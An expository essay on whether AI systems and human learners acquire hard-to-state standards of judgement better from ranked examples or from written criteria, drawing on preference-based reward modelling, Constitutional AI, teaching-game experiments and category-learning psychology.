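# Ranked Examples or Written Criteria: Teaching AI Systems Values That Are Hard to Put into Words

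## Two ways to teach a standard of judgement

People can teach a standard of judgement, such as what makes a short story good or a reply considerate, by describing it in words or by showing examples and indicating which are better. Teachers and craft workers have long used both methods. Some AI developers write lists of principles for a model to follow, and others collect thousands of choices between pairs of outputs and train a model to predict the choices. Showing examples matters most when people can recognise what they value but cannot say what makes it good.

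Suppose a magazine editor reads stories in pairs and reliably picks the one that readers later like better. An assistant who hopes to take over some of the reading asks for reasons, and the editor names economy, a confident opening, and a character who wants something. The assistant applies these criteria to the next fifty pairs and agrees with the editor barely more often than chance. The editor must have a standard, since the picks are consistent, but the assistant cannot work it out from the reasons given.

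This editor is invented, but real editors have given similarly unhelpful answers. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects remarks by experts on how they judge. When *The Paris Review* asked the editor Lish how to tell what is good, he answered, "Instinct, call it". Gottlieb, another editor, attributed the work to the common sense of any good reader. Musicians do name a criterion, but it predicted competition winners poorly in a 2013 study by Tsay that the paper cites. Of 103 professional musicians, 82.3% named sound as the important cue in judging a performance. Yet they picked the actual winners more often from silent video (47.0% of the time) than from sound recordings alone (25.7%, below the 33% expected from guessing). The task was to guess other judges' verdicts, so the study doesn't show how these musicians would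 have ranked the performances themselves.

The editor's assistant can learn the editor's standard in three ways. First, the editor can provide ranked examples, which are two or more stories in order of preference, without reasons. A ranking of just two stories is a pairwise comparison. Second, the editor can write a stated criterion, which describes what is wanted. It may take the form of a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge uses to score each story. Third, the assistant can infer a description from the ranked examples, called a language hypothesis, and use it to judge new stories. A single admired story with nothing to compare it to is a demonstration. The assistant can imitate it but can't tell from it which features matter.

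### What "cannot be put into words" can mean

The modern discussion of standards that people cannot state begins with Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. Polanyi started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do or judge but cannot fully state. Polanyi's examples include riding a bicycle and picking out one's own raincoat among twenty others. Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, points to a difficulty in the idea. The person must know something, but spelling out what it is risks making it explicit. How to teach a standard that people cannot state depends largely on why they cannot state it, and there are at least four possible reasons.

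A judge may be unable to describe a standard that somebody else can put into words. Sorting day-old chicks by sex is the standard example. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, describe experts who sort 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that such experts claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. Yet when Biederman and Shiffrar gave untrained people about a minute of instruction on a single contour cue, their accuracy on 18 difficult photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%, about the level of a sample of experts who judged the same pictures. The experts' 98% is for live birds, and photographs remove part of that job, because the way a sexer handles a bird changes what there is to see. Even so, the result is a reason not to take an expert's inability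 to explain a judgement as proof that no description exists.

A standard can also have a name that the reader does not yet know how to apply. Schön, who studied how architecture students learn to design, described an instructor who may well be able to say what a student needs to know before the student can understand it. Similarly, "find the voice" may be precise advice for another editor but useless to a new assistant. Experienced people can also have trouble applying a written standard. Spangher and colleagues cite work on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's inspections brought them closer to agreement, but adding more rules did not.

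Sometimes a description is possible in principle but too long to be practical. Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), saw that medical knowledge threatened to break down into "ten thousand special cases". Polanyi made a related point about surgeons. A map of the body in a thousand thin slices would fully determine where every organ lies, but someone with only the slices would not know the arrangement as a surgeon does. Thornton objects that the slices, with directions for assembling them, would surely count as an explicit statement of what the surgeon knows. The objection seems right about what can be stated, but a student given this complete description still could not find the organs.

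Finally, some standards may be impossible to capture in words. Naur, a computer scientist, thought that programmers' understanding of their own programs depends on seeing similarities between situations, and that these similarities, like those between faces, tunes or the tastes of wine, cannot be reduced to criteria. Thornton defends a narrower claim. Someone who recognises a raincoat by the way its sleeve, shoulder and colour go together can point to those features and say "like this", but cannot convey them in words alone, away from the coat. On this view, examples contain something that descriptions leave out.

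In Wittgenstein's best-known argument about rules, a pupil learns to continue the series "add 2" and does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes this is going on in the same way. Every example up to 1000 fits the pupil's understanding as well as the teacher's. Repeating the rule does not help, since the pupil can misread it just as consistently. Thornton, following the philosopher John McDowell, concludes that a rule gives explicit directions to people who already share the practice it belongs to. Likewise, a finite set of examples always fits more than one standard, and which one the learner picks up depends on what the learner finds natural.

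Whether a standard can be put into words therefore depends on the reader as well as the standard. A verbalisable criterion is one that somebody can write down so that a given reader, human or model, applies it as intended. The contour cue in the chick photographs comes close to being one, regardless of how much the experts could explain. A non-verbalisable criterion is one that people apply with some consistency but that no available description fully conveys to the given reader. A criterion can move between the two classes when the reader changes or somebody finds better words. An experiment can therefore show that the available descriptions fall short, but not that every possible description would.

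### What the person supplies and what the learner uses

A person can teach a standard through words or examples, and the learner may convert these into the other form before using them, which makes four combinations possible. A study that reports success with "examples" may therefore involve a learner that turned the examples into a description, and a system known for its written principles may in practice use comparisons.

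| | The learner finally uses words | The learner finally uses examples |
|---|---|---|
| **The person supplies words** | A language model scores outputs against a rubric in its prompt | A model applies written principles to pairs of outputs, and another model trains on the resulting comparisons |
| **The person supplies examples** | A model infers a description from ranked pairs and judges new items by it | A model trains on ranked pairs, or receives them in its prompt, and judges new items without stating a criterion |

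An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate outputs, with or without a rubric. When a model learns from ranked pairs in its prompt, without any change to its weights, this is called in-context learning. A reward model is trained on preference data to score outputs, and it need not explain its scores.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early case of training a large neural network directly on people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, so somebody normally has to write a formula for that reward. The researchers wanted to handle tasks for which nobody can write a good formula, and where people can recognise the right behaviour but perhaps not demonstrate it. For example, a person cannot easily steer a robot with many joints and an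 inhuman shape through a backflip. The researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated hopping robot and chose the better clip in each pair. After 900 choices, made in under an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

Any human reader understands "do a backflip", but the learning algorithm of 2017 could not process English. The only description it could have used was a mathematical reward function, and nobody knew how to write one for a backflip, so the criterion was non-verbalisable for the algorithm. People did use words, though: in the standard benchmark tasks, the paid contractors who made the comparisons each first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The comparisons conveyed to the algorithm a criterion that people could already put into words.

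Language models can apply written principles, and five years later *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this ability to train an assistant. Training on human preferences typically took tens of thousands of human labels. The researchers replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten principles in plain language. A model first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to a randomly chosen principle, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, the trained model produced pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons about helpfulness to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), whose scores then guided reinforcement learning. The last stage of training therefore used comparisons,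 but a model had derived the ones about harmlessness from the written principles.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. But the people who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers in the new evaluation had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the change in standard, not from using written principles in place of labelled examples. Written principles do make such a change easier, because developers can edit them instead of collecting new labels.

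### From comparisons to scores

A comparison only gives an order, and reinforcement learning needs a number. Most reward models bridge the gap with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a score r and makes the chance of preferring one item to another depend on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

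If story a has a score of 1.2 and story b a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The editor is expected to pick a in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score has meaning only in relation to the others. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

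Training infers the scores from the choices people made, adjusting the scores until those choices are as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if someone chooses a and 1.31 if they choose b. Repeated choices of b would narrow the gap between the two scores and then raise b's score above a's. Because a neural network computes the score from the item's content, it can also score stories that nobody has compared.

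Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards over each clip and put the sums into this formula. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make slips even when one clip is far better. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from scores, while on Atari games neither was consistently better.

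In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula the backbone of reward modelling and notes that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings in practice, but is sceptical of the formula's assumptions. A single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the chooser's mood and the screen layout. Preferences can also be circular. If the editor prefers a to b for its voice, b to c for its plot and c to a for its ending, no three scores can reproduce all three choices. With ranked examples, the person doesn't have to name a criterion, but the reward model still reduces their judgement to a single score for each example.

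### How much a ranking carries

The answer to "which of these two is better?" has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. A full ordering of five stories has 120 possible values, so it carries at most 6.9 bits (log₂ 120). Asking a consistent judge to compare all ten pairs would give no more information than the full ordering, because some of the answers follow from the others.

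Suppose the editor follows one of 1,024 rules, all equally likely as far as the assistant can tell. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the assistant needs at least ten comparisons to identify the right one, and ten are enough only if each pair splits the remaining rules exactly in half. An uneven split provides less information: if nine in ten of the remaining rules favour the same story, the answer provides about 0.47 bits on average. Mistakes by the judge also reduce the information. A person who answers at random one time in ten is wrong one time in twenty, which lowers the maximum per comparison to about 0.71 bits and raises the minimum for 1,024 rules to about 14 comparisons. One sentence, such as "take the story that stops before the explanation", can identify the rule at once if the words exist and the assistant understands them.

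Descriptions therefore start far ahead, but their errors can be permanent, which lets examples catch up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the editor's written description leaves something out, so an assistant that follows it always misorders 10% of pairs. Suppose another assistant learns only from comparisons and misorders 40/√n per cent of pairs after n of them. That is 20% after 4 comparisons, 10% after 16 and 4% after 100, so the examples overtake the description after the sixteenth comparison.

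Halving the description's permanent error quadruples the number of comparisons a learner needs to match it from examples. If the editor finds better words and the error falls to 5%, the learner needs 64 comparisons. If the description is complete, learning from examples never matches it. Examples may also fail to overtake a poor description if the learner stops improving early, for instance because it saw only pairs of ghost stories and the magazine prints other things.

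### Why a summary can lose information and still help

A language hypothesis seems to offer the best of both routes, since the learner gets the examples and ends up with a sentence. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what the sentence can hold. If S is a summary computed from data D and nothing else, then S cannot contain more information about any further quantity Y than D does:

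I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; D)

Here I, the mutual information, is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and Y can be the editor's choices or the rule behind them. For example, the editor might follow one of four equally likely rules, preferring either short or long stories and either quiet or dramatic endings. Twenty well-chosen comparisons reveal both preferences, which gives two bits of information about the rule. The summary "prefers short stories" keeps one bit, and rewording it can't recover the other without going back to the comparisons. A summary that also included the preference about endings would keep both bits, since the inequality allows information to be lost but doesn't require it.

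Spangher and colleagues build on this ordering. They compare a learner that has the training data with one that has the data compressed into text and another that has it compressed into formulas. They expect the text to carry no more information than the data, and the formulas no more than the text, since a formula is a special case of text. They use the term "articulability gap" for how much better a model trained directly on texts and preferences predicts preferences than a model restricted to written criteria and programs. They found such gaps in all seven fields they studied, from mathematics to fiction.

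Even so, a learner should not always prefer the raw examples. The inequality is about the information present in the data, and a learner with twelve pairs of stories may extract very little of it. If the preferred story happens to be the shorter one in ten of those pairs, a model trained from scratch could learn to prefer shorter stories. A reader who knows fiction might notice that the preferred stories end on an image, write that down, and judge the thirteenth pair correctly. That summary draws on years of reading as well as the data, so the condition "and nothing else" no longer holds. The condition also fails for a criterion written by the editor, who knows the standard itself and can include things that none of the assistant's pairs show.

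The written principles in Constitutional AI work this way. Bai and colleagues note that the principles contain few bits of information, and think they deserve careful study for that reason. A few sentences could steer the assistant because the model applying them had already learnt from vast amounts of human writing what people call harmful, unethical or dangerous. Models also became markedly better at identifying harms as their general capabilities improved. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model can learn generally ethical behaviour from a single written principle. They concluded that a general principle can partly replace a long list aimed at particular harms, but that specific principles are still valuable. A short description therefore mostly picks out something the reader already knows, and can do little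 to teach a standard the reader has never met.

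## Showing against telling: experiments with human teachers and learners

The cleanest way to compare words with examples is to teach an invented rule, because the experimenter then knows exactly what the learner should learn. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) does this with an online two-player game. The teacher sees the value of every object on the screen but cannot touch anything. The learner moves a figure around and collects objects without seeing their values.

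Each level had twenty objects, five in each corner. An object was blue or pink, a square or a triangle, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. A hidden rule made four kinds worth +1 and the other four −1. The learner studied the level for 30 seconds and then had 8 seconds to collect objects. After both players saw the net score, some teachers typed messages, which the learner could read but not answer. Others taught by demonstration, playing the same level themselves while the learner watched. After ten levels, the learner gave the value of each of the eight kinds, and the number of correct answers measured how much of the rule the learner had learned.

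### Harder rules favour words

In the first experiment, 416 people completed the game in pairs, with rules at three levels of difficulty. The researchers measured difficulty by Boolean complexity, the number of times features appear in the shortest logical formula for a rule.

| Level | Boolean complexity | A rule of this kind | Odds of a correct answer with chat, relative to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
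| Low | 1 | Pink objects are good | 1.2 times |
| Intermediate | 4 | Solid pink and hollow blue objects are good | 2.3 times |
| High | 6 | Triangles are good unless solid and pink, and so are solid blue squares | 3.6 times |

The last column comes from the researchers' regression on the learners' answers. The regression assumes a steady trend across the three levels, so the figures are smoothed. If a learner gets six of the eight kinds right after watching replays of the intermediate rule, odds 2.3 times as high correspond to about seven right. Learners did worse on harder rules with either kind of teacher, but the performance of those who watched replays declined more. For the simplest rule, the teacher's method made little difference.

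Learners who watched replays also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude simply that triangles are good. The difference from chat was about half a point of Boolean complexity and statistically weak (p = 0.045). How accurate such a shortcut is depends on the rule. Under the high-complexity rule in the table, "triangles are good" gives the right value for six of the eight kinds. Under the intermediate rule, "pink is good" gives the right value for only four, which is no better than guessing.

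Sumers and colleagues point out that some teachers may have simplified the rule themselves by settling for a "good enough" one that would earn points quickly. People do seem to simplify when they teach with examples. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 people made necklaces to teach a learner the patterns used to build them, and the necklaces were simpler than chance would produce. A model of a teacher who picks examples with few alternative interpretations reproduced this tendency, and a second experiment with 295 people found that simple examples help. The game's results therefore show how well a pair communicated, but not how much of the loss was due to the learner.

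### Taking away the teacher's words

Sumers and colleagues suspected that chat worked better because most of the chat teachers had named features, as in "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". They tested this in a second experiment with 568 people and the two easier rules. Some teachers had the same screen as before. Others saw which objects were positive and which were negative, but not their shape, colour or fill. The learner's screen, the rules and the sequence of levels stayed the same.

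This is the closest controlled test of when unexplained examples do better than words. Usually, cases where a teacher can't explain something in words also differ in other ways, such as a subtler subject or an expert who explains poorly. Here the rule stays the same, and only the teacher who shares a vocabulary with the learner can put it into words. The teacher without that vocabulary is much like the magazine editor, who can pick out the good items but can't say what makes them good.

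Chat teachers who could not see the features described locations instead, as in "top left the top 2 are negative". Such a message describes only the level just played, so it is nearly useless for the next one, where the objects are in different places. These teachers sent more text than the others but taught less. They could in principle have conveyed a lot, and one of them did by typing out the value of every object in every level.

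Hiding the features made no significant difference to how often the replay teachers earned the highest possible score on a level. Across all the replay conditions, they did so in 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75%). The best route depends on where the valuable objects are, so a teacher can follow it without knowing what the objects look like.

With the simplest rule, learners whose chat teachers could not see the features mostly worked out the rule by the end, but slowly, and they collected fewer points over the ten levels than learners who watched replays. With the intermediate rule, their final knowledge was poor as well, but so was that of learners who watched replays, whether or not the teacher could see the features. Hiding the features removed the advantage of words but did not make demonstration a good way to teach a rule of that difficulty, so examples can be the better method simply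 because the alternative has become so bad.

The players' own ratings suggest that demonstration left the difficulty to the learner. At the intermediate level, replay teachers found the game easy, but their learners found it hard. A teacher who demonstrates can just do the task well, leaving the learner to work out why those actions were right. Chat teachers and their learners agreed that the game was easy when the features were visible and hard when they were not.

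The result also held when Sumers and colleagues removed pairs in which the teacher had misunderstood the set-up, and when they ran a follow-up in which the layout made individual objects easier to refer to.

The teacher and learner in the game still differ in important ways from a real editor and assistant. The teacher could not see the features, whereas an editor reads the story and presumably responds to something in it. The learner could see and name all three features and only had to find out which ones mattered, but an assistant who is new to fiction may never notice what the editor is responding to.

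People sometimes lack the right word even for a feature they can see. Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019), in *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, had teachers learn a rule from 50 labelled pictures of invented creatures and then explain it to students in a free two-way chat. The students never saw the pictures, yet their accuracy on new creatures was on average only 5.3 percentage points below their teachers', and the chat took 57 seconds less than studying the pictures had. The larger gaps came from a few teachers who gave odd descriptions, including one who described bugs without wings as "like a worm" and never used the word "wings". Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes, since their answers matched those of their own teacher better than those of other teachers who had learned the same rule.

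### When teacher and learner see different things

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) used an earlier version of the game, in which objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were positive, triangles worthless and squares negative, and colour indicated the size of the gain or loss. The analysis compared 164 pairs with 111 people who played alone, without a teacher.

| Who taught, and what they could see | Learner's mean final score |
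|---|---|
| Chat, with shapes and colours visible | 100 |
| Chat, with only values visible | 59 |
| Replay, with shapes and colours visible | 98 |
| Replay, with only values visible | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |

Players who saw the values directly averaged 168. When chat teachers could not see shapes and colours, their learners did no better on average than learners working alone. Replay teachers were equally useful whether or not they could see these features.

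Chat teachers who could see everything did no better than replay teachers on points, but theirs were the only learners who gave proper weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Learners who watched replays had only a general idea that circles are good. That is a natural conclusion after watching someone collect every circle in a corner, since learners can't tell from the total that two of them were worth 8 points and the third only 2. Teaching in words also had a drawback, because many chat teachers named the best kind of object immediately but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

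How well examples work can depend on how similarly the teacher and learner perceive them. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) had computer programs teach 480 people to sort items on a grid. The program revealed one labelled item per category, and the learner labelled the rest. The program chose items that were informative on its own grid, but those items could be in different places on the learner's grid. Learners generally did better when the two grids were more alike. A teacher with no labelling errors but a very different grid (0.3 on the researchers' scale of similarity) led to about the same accuracy as a teacher with a similar grid (0.8) but 40% of its labels wrong.

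The replay teachers avoided this problem because they hardly chose examples. They played to win, and the best route is the same whatever the learner sees. A teacher who picks a few informative examples has to guess how the learner will interpret them, and can guess wrong.

Playing to win may also be a weak way to demonstrate. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people perform a task differently when they mean to teach it. Algorithms that infer a goal from behaviour also learned more from these deliberate demonstrations. In the 2020 game, a teacher's score in the replay did not count, so teachers could take instructive detours without penalty. Yet Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy among the few replays that fell short of the best score. More skilful demonstrators might have narrowed the lead that words had in the later experiments, but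 their demonstrations would have depended more on what the learner perceives.

### Teachers with no language to begin with

English speakers already have words for the pink triangles in the game, so chat could have succeeded because it drew on a language developed over thousands of years. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) tests teaching without an existing language by training pairs of small neural networks from scratch.

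In their task, every colour and every shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. The teacher network is given the values, and the student network has to pick the best of three objects. A "language" teacher sends up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, all of which start without meaning. A demonstration teacher sends two examples, each showing three objects and the teacher's choice. The researchers trained the teacher and student together over 128,000 games, then tested them on sets of values that were not used in training.

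With three colours and three shapes, demonstration worked better than language. There are only 36 ways to assign the values, and the language pairs had fitted their code too closely to the assignments they had practised. With more colours and shapes, language worked better. Six of each allow 518,400 assignments. Students who learned from demonstrations did steadily worse as the task grew, while students who received symbols continued to do well.

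Yu and colleagues also varied the teacher's competence by changing the share of possible assignments the pair met in training, from 70% down to 5%. At 5%, students who saw demonstrations performed at chance, while students who received symbols still performed well above it, even though their teachers used only two different messages. With so few messages, each must have stood for something general, such as "red and blue are good". A rough generalisation evidently helped students more than two precise examples chosen by a teacher who hardly knew the task.

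Ten symbols allow far more combinations than two demonstrations, so that comparison favours language. But with four colours and four shapes, language also did better when each teacher could send five symbols or five demonstrations, even though the demonstrations then allowed more combinations. In the simulation, therefore, a pair did not need a shared vocabulary at the outset, provided they had enough practice together to build one. The human pairs had only ten rounds and one-way messages, and a teacher who could not see the features could not invent words for them.

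The networks' demonstrations are also the closest these experiments come to ranked examples, because each shows what the teacher passed over as well as what it chose. A replay in the human game is harder to interpret, because an object the teacher left behind may be bad or may just have been too far away to reach in eight seconds. A pair with the better object marked would remove that doubt. Under any of the three rules, four suitable pairs, each with one good and one bad object, would reveal the value of all eight kinds. A teacher who could not see the features would have to choose pairs without knowing which were suitable, and would need more of them. None of the human teachers could mark pairs this way, so the poor results for demonstration on harder rules may not carry over to rankings.

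### Rules that are harder to state

A teacher who has names for the features can state any rule in the human games in one sentence. In *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019) studied differences that are harder to describe. Their teachers learned to tell two types of drawn fish apart, then wrote an explanation, made example fish, or did both. The two types differed clearly in some versions and looked much alike in others.

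Teachers wrote longer explanations when the types of fish looked alike, but not when more features varied. They made more examples when more features varied, but similarity had no detectable effect on the number. So irrelevant detail adds little work to a written explanation, while a fine difference that the learner has to judge by eye adds more. These results only measure the teachers' effort, because most students did so well that the researchers could not compare how much they learned. A later study by Moskvichev and colleagues, summarised in the Santa Fe Institute's *sharing visual categories through language*, found words and examples equally effective when teachers could produce as much material as they liked, and the two together better than either alone. When teachers could produce only a little, words were more reliable.

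People also follow rules in practice that they leave out of their descriptions. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, showed 35 people eight arrangements of coloured blocks in a box, all of which obeyed the same 12 rules about position and contact. The participants packed eight boxes of their own in the same style, then described the patterns in plain English and in a formal notation. On average, an algorithm recovered 92% of the 12 rules from the boxes they had packed, while their English descriptions included 61% and their formal ones 28%. Three of the rules were each mentioned by only one participant, but the algorithm could infer each of them from the boxes of at least 74% of participants.

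This result favors showing less clearly than it appears to, because the algorithm searched for rules in the same notation the researchers had used to write the 12 rules, so it already had the vocabulary it needed. It also tested each rule separately against random placement, so it could credit someone with a rule that their boxes followed only as a side effect of another. Still, the boxes often made clear what the English descriptions left vague. For example, some people wrote that blocks were "clustering" around a corner, and only their boxes showed whether they meant touching the walls or just nearby.

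Even physical skills can be hard to learn by watching alone. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared beginners who only watched and copied an expert with beginners whom the expert also guided by gesture or speech. Those who only copied struck off fewer usable flakes and could hardly reproduce the method. Both guided groups chose where to strike much as the expert did. A gesture can direct the learner's attention to the part of the stone that matters without naming it.

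## Judgements people can make but not explain

In the teaching games, a teacher who could see the right features could state the rule in a sentence. But a person can see everything that matters and judge well without being able to say how. Psychologists create this situation in the laboratory with categories that people can learn to tell apart but have no natural way to describe.

### A true sentence that does not help

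Picture a disc filled with parallel stripes, which may be thick or thin and upright or tilted. Some discs belong to category A and the rest to B. In a rule-based category, a simple rule that treats each feature separately picks out the members, such as "A if the stripes are thick and tilted". In an information-integration category, the learner has to combine the features before deciding anything, as in "A if the stripes are more thick than tilted". Suppose thickness and tilt each run from 0 to 100, and anything above 25 counts as thick or tilted. The two rules then sort three discs like this:

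| Thickness | Tilt | "Thick and tilted" | "More thick than tilted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | A | A |
| 40 | 50 | A | B |
| 20 | 10 | B | A |

A machine that measured stripe width and angle of lean on these scales could follow either rule without error. A person has no such scales and cannot see whether a given width is "more" than a given angle, so the same rule is a verbalisable criterion for the machine but not for the person.

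In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) had 58 students sort 600 of these discs and told them after each answer whether it was correct. Each student learned only one of the two rules. About half also received the rule in words before they started and a reminder after every mistake. The table gives average accuracy over the last 50 discs.

| Rule | Feedback only | Feedback and the rule in words |
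|---|---|---|
| Thick and tilted | 65% | 82% |
| More thick than tilted | 80% | 80% |

The sentence about thick and tilted stripes improved students' results by 17 percentage points, while the sentence about more thick than tilted didn't improve them. Students given the second sentence were also about as likely to sort the way it described as students without it. In the first 100 trials, 7 of the 15 students with the sentence did so, and 7 of the 16 without it. Students still had plenty of room to improve at that stage, so the sentence's lack of effect wasn't just because they had already learned all they could.

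Without instructions, students did better on the rule that resists description than on the one that is easy to state. Only 3 of the 13 students who had to discover "thick and tilted" were using a rule of that form by the end, compared with 13 of the 14 who had heard it. Rosedahl and colleagues think that people start with rules about a single feature and rarely try combinations. They cite an experiment in which people sorted 100 lines into two groups five times, in any way they liked. Almost all of the hundreds of sortings used only one feature. In the games of Sumers and colleagues, the learners who watched replays also settled on rules that were too simple. So unexplained examples can be a poor way to teach a standard that a single sentence would have conveyed, because the learner never thinks of the right hypothesis.

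The pandemic stopped the study at 58 students instead of the planned 104, so the groups were small, but the difference for the rule-based category was still clear. The discs are also unusually simple, with two features that both matter and are visible at a glance. An X-ray contains much that is irrelevant, and words can at least tell a beginner where to look. Words can also give a beginner a rough rule to start from. Rosedahl and colleagues give the example of calcifications in a mammogram. A radiologist judges them partly by whether their shapes and sizes look unusual, which is hard to describe, but a beginner can do better than chance with the rule that five or more in a cubic centimetre call for further examination.

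The experiment also did not test every possible description. The sentence did not specify how much thickness balances how much tilt, and showing students a few discs marked as borderline cases might have made it usable. Students who heard "thick and tilted" also had to learn from feedback where thick begins, but they could learn the cutoff for each feature separately. The result shows that a description can be true, complete and short but still useless to the person who receives it.

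### One way of learning or two

The researchers who developed these tasks explain the results with a theory called COVIS, for "competition between verbal and implicit systems", in which people have two systems for learning categories. The verbal system tries out rules that a person could state, and it relies on working memory to hold the current rule. The procedural system gradually links what a person sees to a response, without any rule and outside awareness. It depends on reward. When a response is right, the brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the connections that were just active. Telling a person the rule can help the verbal system, but the procedural system cannot use it.

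If this is right, the procedural system should learn poorly when the answer comes before the example, because there is then no response to reward. Ashby, Maddox and Bohil tested this prediction in an influential 2002 experiment, which Edmunds, Milton and Wills later re-examined in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*. The items were lines of different lengths and orientations. In observational training, people saw a category label and then a line from that category. In feedback training, they saw the line, chose a category and then found out whether they were right. The order made little difference for a rule about one feature, such as "short lines are A", but people learned information-integration categories considerably better from feedback. Feedback's advantage was about 15 percentage points larger for these categories than for a one-feature rule that the researchers had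 deliberately made harder.

An assistant learning from an editor's ranked pairs has the same two options. It can read fifty pairs with the editor's picks already marked, or choose a story from each pair and then see which one the editor picked. If COVIS is correct, choosing first matters most for the standards the editor cannot describe.

Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2011), in *Systems of category learning*, reviewed what researchers often present as the best evidence for multiple systems and concluded that it does not stand up to scrutiny. One of their objections is that a change can affect accuracy on one task more than on another even when only one system is at work, because accuracy need not rise in a straight line with learning. Suppose a single quantity d measures learning on both tasks, and accuracy follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A training method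 that raises d from 1 to 2 on a hard task lifts accuracy from 73% to 88%. If the same method raises d from 3 to 4 on an easy task, accuracy rises only from 95% to 98%. The gain in accuracy is 12 percentage points smaller on the easy task, even though the method raised d by 1 on both.

State-trace analysis can avoid this mistake. The researcher plots accuracy on one task against accuracy on the other, with one point for each training condition. If all the points lie on a single rising curve, whatever its shape, one underlying quantity is enough to explain them. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied this test to 63 data sets from papers that Ashby and Valentin had listed in support of COVIS in *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning*. Only 10 of the 63 departed significantly from a single curve, and the data from the 2002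 experiment on feedback were not among them. The test requires strong evidence to reject a single curve, so these results don't prove that there is only one system. But they remove most of the support that the list seemed to provide for COVIS.

Edmunds and colleagues suspected a more specific flaw in the 2002 experiment. The rule-based category depended on one feature and the information-integration category on two, so the tasks differed in more than whether people could describe them. The researchers repeated the comparison with 80 people and a rule-based category that used both features ("short and upright"). Feedback now helped to a similar degree with both categories. The Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, was 0.18 for the difference that COVIS predicts, and values below a third count as evidence against it. In a further experiment, with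 40 people and an easier version of "short and upright", feedback again worked better than seeing the label first.

Supporters of COVIS have replied that difficulty alone cannot explain all the findings. Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl (2019), in *Dissociations between rule-based and information-integration categorization*, point out that researchers can turn a one-feature category into an information-integration category by rotating it 45 degrees on a graph of the two features. The distances between items stay the same, yet people learn the rotated version much more slowly. Ashby and colleagues reasoned that if there were only one learning system, a single measure of difficulty should predict performance on both kinds of task. They tried 13 measures from psychology and machine learning, and none did. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, learned the two versions equally well, as do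 pigeons and rats. Monkeys, like people, find the one-feature version easier, so its advantage cannot come from language.

The reply is stronger against a simple account of difficulty than against the idea of a single system. Ashby and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every possible measure. Their measures also describe the categories, whereas critics such as Edmunds and colleagues are concerned with how much a person has to attend to and remember. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are hard for both sides to explain. People sorted rectangles of dots and found out how they had done either at once or after every six answers. The delay lowered final accuracy on the information-integration category from 82% to 71%, but hardly affected a one-feature rule (85% and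 84%). In an earlier experiment with lines, such a delay had hurt performance on a two-feature rule as much as on an information-integration category. The 2025 experiments reproduced that result with lines, but with the rectangles the information-integration category suffered more. The result with rectangles is hard to explain with a single system, while COVIS does not easily explain why the choice of pictures should matter.

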